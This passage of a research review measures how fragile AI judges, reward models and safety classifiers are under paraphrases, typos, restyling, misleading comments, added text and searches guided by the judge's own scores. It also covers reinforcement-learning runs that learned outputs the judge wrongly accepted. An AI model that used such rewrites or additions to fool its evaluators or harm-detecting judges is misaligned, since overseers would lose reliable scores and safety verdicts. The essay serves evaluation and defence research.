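| Better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 71% → 68% | 95% → 81% |
| Code comments call the better program "bad" and the worse one "good" | 93% → 22% | 70% → 18% | 99% → 42% |
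| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 55% → 53% | 97% → 83% |

Paraphrases degraded the performance of all three models more than typos did, even though paraphrases are fluent. Part of this effect may be legitimate, because a language model that rewords a clumsy response may also improve it, and Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks of the paraphrases.

Readers can't tell the look-alike letters from the originals, but the model receives different characters, and its accuracy falls close to chance. An image corruption that faint would have almost no effect on a classifier. Judges are more fragile than image classifiers in this respect, since a tester can find an invisible but very harmful change without a search. The weakness is easy to fix, because a program can convert the letters back before the text reaches the judge.

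Hand-designed distractions had the most extreme effects. With the misleading code comments, all three models in the table did worse than guessing, so they were often following the comments instead of judging the code. The tester has to know which program is better to write those comments, whereas fog can be added to an image without knowing its label. The comments are therefore a harsher test than an image corruption, even though the tester writes them without consulting the judge.

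In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, the better response always put its final answer in a box and the worse one always put it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could score well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork-Reward 8B fell from 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models, while one other model gained a point. Skywork's score was still well above guessing, so it was not relying on format alone.

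### Why accuracy hides flips

QRM 8B became more accurate when its input contained typos, and improved even more, from 70% to 91%, when Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of both programs. These gains don't show robustness, because the model must have changed many verdicts to improve so much. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of verdicts that flip from wrong to right and the number that flip from right to wrong, so it can stay the same even when many verdicts change.

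For a choice between two responses, the accuracies before and after put limits on the flip rate. If they are *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* at least 1, then

$$|a-b|\;\le\;F\;\le\;2-a-b.$$

The share of flipped verdicts is at its lower limit when all flips go in one direction, and at its upper limit when the judge's errors before and after the rewrite have no items in common. Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 75% on paraphrases, so between 16% and 34% of its verdicts flipped. QRM's accuracy fell only from 55% to 53% on the format swap, but anywhere from 2% to 92% of its verdicts could have flipped.

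Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on brittleness because some transformations greatly changed the scores of the two responses without changing their ranking. Those changes would affect a developer who trains another model on the scores.

The same caution applies to a recent reassuring result. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step at which a recorded task went wrong, then had a language model paraphrase the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, neither a detectable change. Because accuracy can stay stable while individual verdicts change, the audit also counts how many verdicts went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

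### Typos and careless spelling

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to ImageNet-C. It tests four judges on the same 3,822 texts, damaged in five ways at five intensities. Each text answers a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. The judge decides whether the answer points to the first person, the second or neither. The table gives flip rates at an intensity of 0.3, which Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real online writing.

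| Judge | Punctuation removed | Informal spelling | Typos | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 4.3% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The three open models ran without random sampling, so their flips come from the damage. GPT-5.4's flips may instead be random variation, because its flip rate stays near 2% whatever the damage, and its flips under typos split almost evenly between those towards a person (30) and those away from one (24). Ryu and colleagues compared the verdict on each damaged text with a single verdict on the clean one, which does not remove such variation. GPT-5.4 may therefore be the most robust of the four.

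Typos turned 240 of Llama's neutral verdicts into verdicts that the text pointed to one person, and only two verdicts changed the other way. Typos alone therefore raised the share of texts it judged to point to one person by about six percentage points. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict depends on the whole text, while a single phrase left intact can be enough for the other verdicts.

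### Formatting and polish

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on safety benchmarks and student essays and concluded that formatting changes, such as extra blank lines, hurt judges more than paraphrases do. The design is too weak to support this. Most of the tests used ten texts, and a score of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Dev and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict with an expected label instead of the judge's own earlier verdict, so an error on the original text counts against the judge in every test.

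On essays, the score averaged over the four judges was 35% to 53% after reformatting, 60% after paraphrasing, and only 38% on exact copies. Since unchanged essays scored just as badly as reformatted ones, reformatting cannot explain the low scores. On FORTRESS, one of the safety benchmarks, the score was higher after reformatting (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%).

Ludwick and Hsiao compared this harness with their own, which designs new tests for each judge and includes edits that should change the score. They used both to rank 11 judges that assess whether summaries are faithful to their sources. The rank correlation with performance on human-labelled examples was 0.85 for their tests and 0.10 for the harness. A small, fixed set of rewrites may therefore be a poor guide to which judge is better, even when the rewrites are sound.

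*Judging a Review by its Cover* has a much larger sample. It compares 674 scientific peer reviews written by people with 4,044 rewrites by language models that keep each reviewer's judgments and arguments. GPT-5-mini scored both versions on 29 measures of review quality, such as depth and fairness. Human annotators checked 50 pairs, and 94% of their answers rated the two versions as giving an author equivalent feedback.

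For each measure, the researchers tested whether rewriting shifted the average score and whether the shift was small enough to ignore. Twenty-three of the 29 measures shifted significantly. Seven met the robustness criterion, including one whose shift was significant but negligible in size. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 classifications stayed the same.

Rewriting raised some scores and lowered others. In one family of measures, the rewrites gained 0.38 points out of 5 for comprehensiveness and 5.6 out of 100 overall, perhaps because the judge scored polish as if it were substance. In another family, which compares each review with one written by a person, they lost 1.2 points out of 10 for analytical depth. A developer who combined the two families might see no overall effect of rewriting.

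The seven measures classed as robust can still change substantially in individual cases, because the criterion limits only the average shift. That shift can be up to 0.2 standard deviations of the individual changes, so a more variable measure is allowed a larger average shift. One of the seven, the number of insights in a review, fell by an average of only 0.36 after rewriting, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 5.3 insights. Some of that spread may be noise in the judge, which the study doesn't separate out.

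### Rewording the judge's instructions

In Weng and colleagues' test of reworded safety policies, five judges labeled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Four of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was a frontier-scale model. The table gives the flip rate on plain repetition and the excess flip rate for three kinds of equivalent rewrite.

| Judge | Repetition | New sentence structure | New words | Exceptions moved to the front | All three, pooled |
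|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |

The judges' verdicts did depend on the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

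The correction for noise changes which judge looks best. Adding the repetition rate back to the pooled excess gives a total of about 5.5% for GPT-5.6-sol and 4.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A policy writer can use the excess to see how much the wording matters, but the total is the relevant figure for someone who runs the judge once and acts on the verdict.

The subtraction may also remove too much. Weng and colleagues used the majority verdict from three runs of each original prompt as the reference. When the runs split two to one, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, but only one of the three runs differs from the majority. The noise in a comparison with the majority can therefore be as little as half the rate in the table. Halving the correction would put GPT-5.6-sol's excess at about 2% instead of slightly below zero.

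Weng and colleagues warn that 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases. But they did not correct this share for noise. A judge that changes 6% of its verdicts when shown the same case again would produce some of these flips even if wording had no effect.

The results also depend on the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess under the first policy and the highest under a second. Gemini 3 Flash gave many replies that a program could not read, and counting each as a flip would raise its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

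*JudgeSense* covers more judges (25), with 880 items and pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" People did not certify these pairs as equivalent. Among judges with low enough noise, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points for rating the coherence of a summary, 6 for factual accuracy, 5 for choosing the better response and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the benchmark's threshold of two points.

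*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found large differences between questions. It measures agreement across paraphrased prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over five judges, kappa fell from a baseline of about 0.9 to between 0.26 and 0.39 when the question was whether a dialogue was interesting, specific, understandable or good, but only to 0.69 when it was whether an answer was grounded in its source. Similarly, most of the robust peer-review measures were tied to identifiable content, and most of the sensitive ones to broad impressions. A judge's stability therefore depends partly on the question, and a developer can improve it by asking a more concrete one.

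### Whether newer and larger judges do better

Newer and larger judges mostly handle damaged text better. In Ryu and colleagues' test, the two judges from 2026 changed far fewer verdicts than the older and smaller ones, but the test covered only four judges, which also differed in maker. Wu and colleagues found no such pattern among reward models from 2024, where large and small models had similar drops in score. Swapping neighbouring letters lowered the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's score from 83% to 66%, a larger drop than that of its 8-billion-parameter relative.

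For reworded instructions, the answer depends on whether one subtracts the noise. *JudgeSense* includes three sizes of Qwen3, which differ in their number of parameters (in billions):

| Agreement of Qwen3 judges | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, after rewording | 85.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| Factual accuracy, on repetition | 91.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Coherence, after rewording | 56.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% |
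| Coherence, on repetition | 72.8% | 78.0% | 97.6% |

The larger judges' verdicts are more consistent in every row. But for coherence, the gap between repetition and rewording grows from 17 points to 27, so the largest judge looks the most sensitive to wording after the correction. This is probably because noise hid much of the smaller judges' sensitivity, and their coherence results fall below the benchmark's 90% limit. *JudgeSense* concludes that size within a family does not predict stability. That is true of the corrected figures, but a user who needs a repeatable verdict would still be better off with the largest of these three.

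Larger judges are not more consistent in every model family. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 74% of its coherence ratings after a rewording, while the smaller Claude Haiku kept 79%. Mistral Medium, the most consistent of the 25 judges on this task, still changed 11% of its ratings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges are less swayed by the order and length of answers but are still affected by both.

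The trend resembles the one for image models, where training on more data improved corruption robustness while adversarial robustness stayed low. A low average flip rate doesn't show whether judges also have low adversarial robustness, because it doesn't test the worst rewrite of each item. To check the effect of their random choices, Ryu and colleagues damaged the same texts four times with different random errors, and Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 12.3%, 10.9%, 11.7% and 12.4%. The flip rate is very stable, but the share of texts vulnerable to at least one of the four versions could be anywhere from about 12%, if the same texts flipped each time, to 47%, if different texts did.

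## How judges respond when rewrites are selected by their verdicts

Tests that select changes using an AI judge's own verdicts often find far more failures than tests with preset changes. In one audit, preset changes altered 3.4% of a judge's verdicts, while optimized changes altered 70%. It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from the selection itself, because many of the tests that use selection add text to an answer instead of rewording it, and few compare selected and unselected rewrites of the same kind.

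### How the average and the worst case come apart

The worst-of-*k* flip rate depends on both the flip rate and whether a few items account for most of the flips. For independent random rewrites, a simple formula relates the two rates.

Let *p* be the chance that a random rewrite flips a particular item. The flip rate *F* is the average of *p* over all items, and after *k* independent rewrites the worst-of-*k* flip rate is

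$$W_k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big],\qquad F\;\le\;W_k\;\le\;1-(1-F)^k.$$

The upper limit applies when all items are equally fragile, and the lower limit when every item either always flips or never flips. The table compares three judges, each with a flip rate of 2%. For the first judge, the chance that an item flips at least once in 100 rewrites is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

| How a 2% flip rate is spread | 1 rewrite | 10 rewrites | 100 rewrites |
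|---|---|---|---|
| Every item flips on 2% of rewrites | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| A fifth of the items flip on 10% of rewrites | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| 2% of the items always flip | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Testing two rewrites per item gives some idea of how *p* varies between items. With 10,000 items, the first judge in the table would flip on both rewrites of about 4 items, and the last judge on both rewrites of about 200. But items on which a judge flips once in a thousand rewrites barely affect this count, even though a search that tries thousands of rewrites per item would probably find one that flips the judge.

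A judge that never flips in a small test may still flip often when the worst of many rewrites is selected. If a tester tries one rewrite on each of 300 items and sees no flips, the true flip rate could still be near 1%, since a judge with that rate would show no flips in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, an item has up to a 63% chance of flipping at least once in 100 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the worst-of-100 rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a flip. The near-zero excess flip rate that Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6-sol therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to the worst rewrite of each item.

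### What feedback adds to sampling

This arithmetic assumes that the rewrites are random draws from one source. A search guided by the judge's scores can do better than random sampling by building up a harmful rewrite step by step, as the synonym-swapping attacks did.

Suppose a text has ten places with two possible wordings each. In each place, one wording raises the judge's score slightly, and the verdict changes only when all ten places have the higher-scoring wording. A random rewrite has a 1 in 1,024 chance of changing the verdict. A search that uses the score can test one place at a time and needs only 11 queries, one for the starting text and one for each place. Real wordings interact, so a real search gains less. If the judge returns only its verdict, the other 1,023 versions all get the same result, so the search is no better than guessing.

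### Why the winner needs a fresh score

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores also keeps the luckiest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives how much the best of *K* candidates overstates its true gain. Leaving out any error that all the candidates share, the average overstatement is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ is the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 2.83 for 256.

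If a judge scores 20 rewrites that all deserve the same score, and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring rewrite will appear on average 0.93 points better than the mean. On average, this lead will disappear when the judge scores that rewrite again. If real differences between the rewrites account for half of the variance in scores, half of the apparent lead is real.

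The problem is worse for a search that accepts a rewrite whenever its score goes up. If a rewrite lowers the true score by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the measured score will still rise about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured change is too high by 1.53 points on average, so a harmful rewrite looks like an improvement of about half a point.

The remedy is to score the selected rewrite again, using judge calls that played no part in selecting it. Statistical corrections also help, but only partly. In simulations of model leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that a correction reduced the inflation of the winning score, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

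### Search without an attacker

Developers often choose outputs by a judge's score without intending to fool the judge. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but the judge scores it above every good one, selecting the best of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of returning such an answer.

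A judge's average performance is a poor guide to how well it selects among rewrites. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random, and the chosen answer has an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The judge's scores can still correlate well with quality over the whole dataset if they track quality on easy prompts.

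Reinforcement learning goes further by making highly scored outputs more common in the next round. If an output's odds start at one in a million and double every round, they are about even after 20 rounds. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten training runs on one set of mathematics problems, and three of ten on another, came to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepted.

Safety researchers can run into the same problem when they measure how easily a chatbot produces harmful text. Some methods draw up to 10,000 responses to one request and count a success if a judge flags any as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged, and these people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but 22%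 is the correct share and fits the paper's description of ratings becoming rarer towards the harmful end.) In one comparison, the method that draws many responses had the highest success rate as usually reported and the lowest after correction for wrong flags.

But selection by a judge can also produce real improvements. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised rejected scientific papers in response to reviews and ratings from an AI judge. Its papers' scores rose more than those of a system that revised without reviews, and a second AI judge, which had not guided the revisions, also preferred the later versions. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the experiments and their execution, so the higher scores were at least partly deserved.

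In *Review Arcade* (2026), scores rose significantly after ten rounds of review and editing, even when the instructions forbade any profound change to the content. This result is harder to interpret because some of the edits restructured the papers substantially, so a fair reader might also have found the papers better.

### Selected and unselected paraphrases

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the average and the worst case. Kaneko paraphrased only the abstracts of papers that conferences had not accepted, using 128 papers for each of five conferences and three AI reviewers. The table gives average ratings on the NeurIPS scale, which runs from 1 to 6.

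| Abstract | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 |
| Paraphrased without feedback | 2.5 |
| Paraphrased with feedback, highest-scoring version kept | 2.9 to 4.8 |

The range in the last row covers five paraphrasing models. Three people rated how well a sample of 64 abstracts kept its meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means identical meaning. Their average rating was about 1.7 both with and without feedback, so selection did not visibly favour paraphrases that changed the meaning. Both averages were below 2, so some paraphrases of each kind changed the meaning at least slightly.

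Both methods drew the same number of paraphrases, about 256 for each paper. Kaneko does not say whether the 2.5 is the average rating of the unguided paraphrases or the rating of the best one. If it is the best rating, the gap between the last two rows reflects only the effect of learning from earlier scores, but if it is the average, the gap also includes the effect of picking the best of many paraphrases.

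The average seems more likely than the maximum. Each candidate's score in the search was the mean of eight reviews. If we guess that single reviews of the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 256 equally good paraphrases would score about 0.5 above the average by chance. The observed gain was only 0.2. A maximum could be that low if Kaneko scored the winner again with new reviews, but this is also unclear from the paper.

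The choice of papers may also have inflated every gain over the originals. Kaneko kept only papers that the AI reviewer had rated below half the maximum. Some of these were probably rated low by chance and would have scored higher on a second reading without any paraphrase. If the 2.3 comes from the first reading, this could explain some or all of the gain from unguided paraphrasing.

Luck cannot explain the largest gains, though. Kaneko also tested the selected abstracts on AI reviewers that were not used in the search. Averaged over the five conferences, ratings rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with the others. Roughly a third to three-fifths of the gain carried over to reviewers whose noise could not have influenced the selection.

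In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran Kaneko's method as a baseline against two AI reviewers and got much smaller gains. Scores rose by 0.46 and 0.27 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.0 to 2.2 points on a similar scale in Kaneko's tests. Rewriting the whole paper once, after one round of reviews, raised scores by 0.33 and 0.25 points, nearly as much as the search did. The smaller gains may be partly due to the different papers and one different reviewer, or to researchers putting less effort into tuning a rival method than their own.

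Their own search, which could change all of a paper's presentation but not its data, equations or results, raised ratings by 1.21 points on average, and about 75% of papers gained at least one point. These changes are looser than paraphrases because they can alter a paper's emphasis and its claims of importance. On a subset of the papers, repeated revision that did not aim to game the reviewer produced more than half of the full search's gain. Ratings levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, so the reviewers were still responding to content.

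Some of the gain occurs even when rewrites are not selected by their verdicts. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), language models rewrote 60 papers once, without iterating on scores, and every AI reviewer raised more ratings than it lowered.

### How much of a reported success is chance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, accounted for noise more carefully. They searched for higher-scoring abstracts for 80 rejected conference papers, then compared eight reviews of each original with eight reviews of the selected version. The average rating rose for more than 60% of the papers, but the increase was statistically significant for only about 38%.

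These figures count the best of three search strategies for each paper. Even if the rewrites had no effect, the highest of three new averages would beat the original's average about three times in four, ignoring ties, so the 60% is not evidence of an effect by itself. At most about 15% of papers should pass the significance test by luck in any of three attempts, so the 38% is evidence of an effect.

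Only one of the three strategies had to preserve the abstract's meaning, and it was not the most effective. Another allowed claims that the paper did not support. Meaning-preserving rewrites therefore achieved at most 38% in this experiment.

The successful papers' ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another. Averaging only the successes exaggerates the effect, for the same reason that keeping the highest score does. If the other papers gained nothing, the averages over all papers would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3.

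The search was less effective on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is a smaller share of the text. It succeeded on four papers with one reviewer and on one with the other. A 5% significance test would produce about one success in 20 by chance. A larger search might have been more effective. For one conference paper on which the first search had failed, a search with about 17 times the budget raised the rating by a further point.

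### Preset and optimized additions to harmful text

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. One was a classifier trained for this task, and three were small chat models prompted to do it. Every change to a response added text and left the harmful text intact, so the changes are not meaning-preserving rewrites, although the correct verdict stays the same. Two people examined 80 responses whose verdicts had flipped, and after settling five disagreements they found all 80 still harmful.

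Gao first tried four preset additions on the harmful responses each judge had caught. This is one of the few tests of judges to report a worst-of-*k* flip rate.

| Judge | Average flip rate of the four presets | At least one of the four flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73% | 100% |

The classifier's four flip rates add up to only 3.8%, and its worst-of-4 rate is close to that sum, so the presets flipped almost entirely different responses. For Qwen2.5 7B, one preset flipped 83% of the verdicts, and the other three flipped no additional ones.

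The chat models failed the preset test so badly that an optimized test would show little more. However, their failure rates are based on few responses, because they had missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses before any change, and Qwen2.5 3B had caught only 16.

Feedback from the classifier made a large difference only when the search could go beyond preset additions. A search that used the classifier's confidence to choose among preset additions flipped 1 of 15 verdicts (6.7%), but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. A search that used the classifier's gradient to choose the added text flipped 21 of 30 verdicts (70%) with a small budget.

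This closely resembles the image result, except that random noise and an optimized perturbation can have the same size, whereas Gao's presets are ordinary sentences and the gradient search could choose any string of text. The audit includes no test with random strings of the same length, so some of the 70% may come from adding unfamiliar text rather than from optimizing it. The gradient search also requires the judge's internal parameters, which users of a commercial judge do not have.

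### Restyling compared with added text

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested the same classifier and three other safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model restyled the responses in three ways, for instance as a news report. People relabelled the restyled responses and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. In a second test, the researchers kept the original responses and added one of three fixed texts meant to mislead the judge. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

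| Judge | Original | Worst of three styles | Worst of three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses but failed completely on responses with added text. The HarmBench classifier did best on the additions but had the largest increase in misses after restyling. Results on one kind of change therefore predicted results on the other poorly, even though neither kind changed the correct verdict. A stronger version of one addition raised the HarmBench classifier's misses to 94%, so its good result on the additions depended on which presets the testers had chosen.

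Eiras and colleagues call the additions adversarial attacks, but they wrote the texts in advance and did not search for the worst change to each response. The style changes were also preset. The experiment compares meaning-preserving changes with hostile additions, but it does not test how restyling would affect judges if the rewrites were selected by their verdicts.

### How the judge's instructions change the result

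The same attack can be nearly harmless or nearly always successful depending on the prompt template, the fixed instructions that surround the answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, gave judges a good translation and a deliberately poor one with misleading text inserted. They tried three common templates and a fourth they had tuned to resist such insertions. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good translation, averaged over three attacks.

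| Judge | Plain | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

The differences were larger for a single attack, with Mistral failing 37.5% of the time with the plain template, 96% with Arena-Hard and 14% with the tuned one. No common template was safest for every judge, so a robustness figure applies to a judge together with its instructions. Unlike flip rates, these failure rates include mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

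The tuned template was also selected on a narrow measurement. Li, Xu and colleagues started from the Arena-Hard template and chose changes that helped OpenChat resist one attack on Chinese-to-English translations. Across all six translation directions, OpenChat failed against that attack 14% of the time with the tuned template, compared with 3% with the Arena-Hard template. The tuned template did help the other three judges on average, but the paper's claim that it consistently beats existing templates is wrong.

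In the same study, a fixed template that combined several tricks beat all seven optimization methods on all four judges in the main comparison, so optimized changes don't always do more damage. Most of those methods ran with small budgets, and some optimized against a different model than the one being tested. A weak or poorly targeted search can make a judge look safer than it is, just as a weak attack can with an image classifier.

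### How few comparisons isolate selection

To isolate the effect of selection, a tester would compare rewrites chosen with and without the judge's verdicts, keeping the items, the source and number of rewrites, and the check on meaning the same. The judge would then give each chosen rewrite a new score. None of these studies clearly does all of this.

| Study | What changed | Is the meaning preserved? | Comparison without selection |
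|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Wording of the abstract | Mostly, by human rating | Same number of paraphrases, but average or maximum unclear |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract | Required in one of three strategies | Original only |
| Yang, Sha and colleagues | Presentation of the paper | Data and results fixed, framing changed | One rewrite after a round of reviews |
| Gao | Text added to the response | No, but the right verdict is unchanged | Preset additions of a different kind |
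| Eiras and colleagues | Style, or added text | For style only | Both conditions preset |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Mostly added text | No | Fixed templates of a different kind |

A first version of the missing test could be run without a new attack. For a second safety policy, Weng and colleagues collected 750 human-annotated rewrites for 150 records, about five per record. With data like these, a tester could take the rewrites that people marked as equivalent and count the records on which at least one changes the verdict. Running the original prompt the same number of times would show how often the verdict changes from noise alone.

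## Whether training or voting can protect a judge against the worst rewrite

Training and voting can each protect a text classifier against the worst of a huge number of rewrites, but only if the developer can list the permitted word changes in advance. With such a list, classifiers of film reviews have reached a guaranteed accuracy of 74% to 87% against every combination of the listed changes. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a text. When any paraphrase is allowed, developers of AI judges can reduce how often rewrites flip a verdict on average, and can make it harder to search for a rewrite that does, but they have no method that reliably prevents the search from succeeding.

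### Training on random rewrites or on a worst-case bound

The simplest protection is to add randomly rewritten texts to the training data. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested how well this works. They trained small networks to label film reviews as positive or negative, and let an attacker replace every word with any of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review about 10³¹ permitted versions. One network was trained on only the original reviews. Another was also trained on four random versions of each review, and a third was trained to minimize an upper bound on its loss over all the permitted versions.

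They repeated the comparison on SNLI, where the attacker could change only the second sentence in each pair. In the table, "under search" is accuracy on the versions a genetic algorithm found, and "guaranteed" is the share of texts for which the bound proves that no permitted version causes an error.

| Training | Film reviews, under search | Film reviews, guaranteed | SNLI, under search | SNLI, guaranteed |
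|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| With random versions | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| On the upper bound | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For each task, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures, because a search can miss errors and a guarantee can understate accuracy.

On SNLI, whose sentences are short, training on random versions worked nearly as well as training on the bound. It did far worse on film reviews, which can run to hundreds of words, and using as many as 64 random versions of each review did not close the gap. The search could still cause errors in the network trained on random versions by changing many words at once. Against the network trained on the bound, it either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Many of the answers that AI judges read are as long as a film review, so training a judge on random rewrites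 would probably leave a similar gap.

The bound comes from a method called interval bound propagation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. For every position in the text, the method records the lowest and highest value that each number can take across the permitted words. It then works out the lowest and highest value of everything the network computes from them. If one step computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.2 and 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The last step gives the highest possible loss, *U*, and training minimises

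$$(1-\kappa)\,L+\kappa\,U,$$

where *L* is the loss on the original text and κ sets the weight of the worst case.

The ranges are wider than they need to be, because the highest *a* and the lowest *b* may come from different words, and the excess grows with each layer. An ordinary network therefore gets almost no guarantee, even for texts on which the search finds no error. Training on the bound works partly by tightening the ranges.

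The training also lowered accuracy, from 89% to 81% on unaltered reviews and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Afterwards, checking the guarantee for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours.

Giving similar words one shared representation as a defense can merge words with opposite meanings, because similarity forms chains. Jia and colleagues found that following the chains would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

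### Training for consistent scores

Reward models are much larger than these networks, and their developers have mostly used paraphrases instead of word lists. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response *y* in their training data into a second version *ỹ*. They then trained a reward model *R* to minimise

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where *x* is the prompt and *s* is the score that people gave. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls how heavily. The table shows how often each model preferred the better response before and after the reWordBench transformations.

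| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training | Training for consistent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On the chat prompts, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. About three points of that seven-point reduction came from lower accuracy on the original prompts, and the rest came from higher accuracy on the transformed ones. On the safety prompts, accuracy fell on both the original and transformed versions, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data had no explicit safety examples.

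The training also helped with kinds of change it had not included. On chat prompts, the average drop over all transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. A third model, which used the paraphrases only as extra training examples, improved less, with an overall drop of 12.2 points on chat. So the penalty on score differences added to the benefit of the extra text.

None of the transformations was tailored to a particular model, so the experiment did not test the worst rewrite. It came closest when Wu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, either as the final output or as training data for a chatbot, which is a mild form of selection. Another language model preferred the results from the consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

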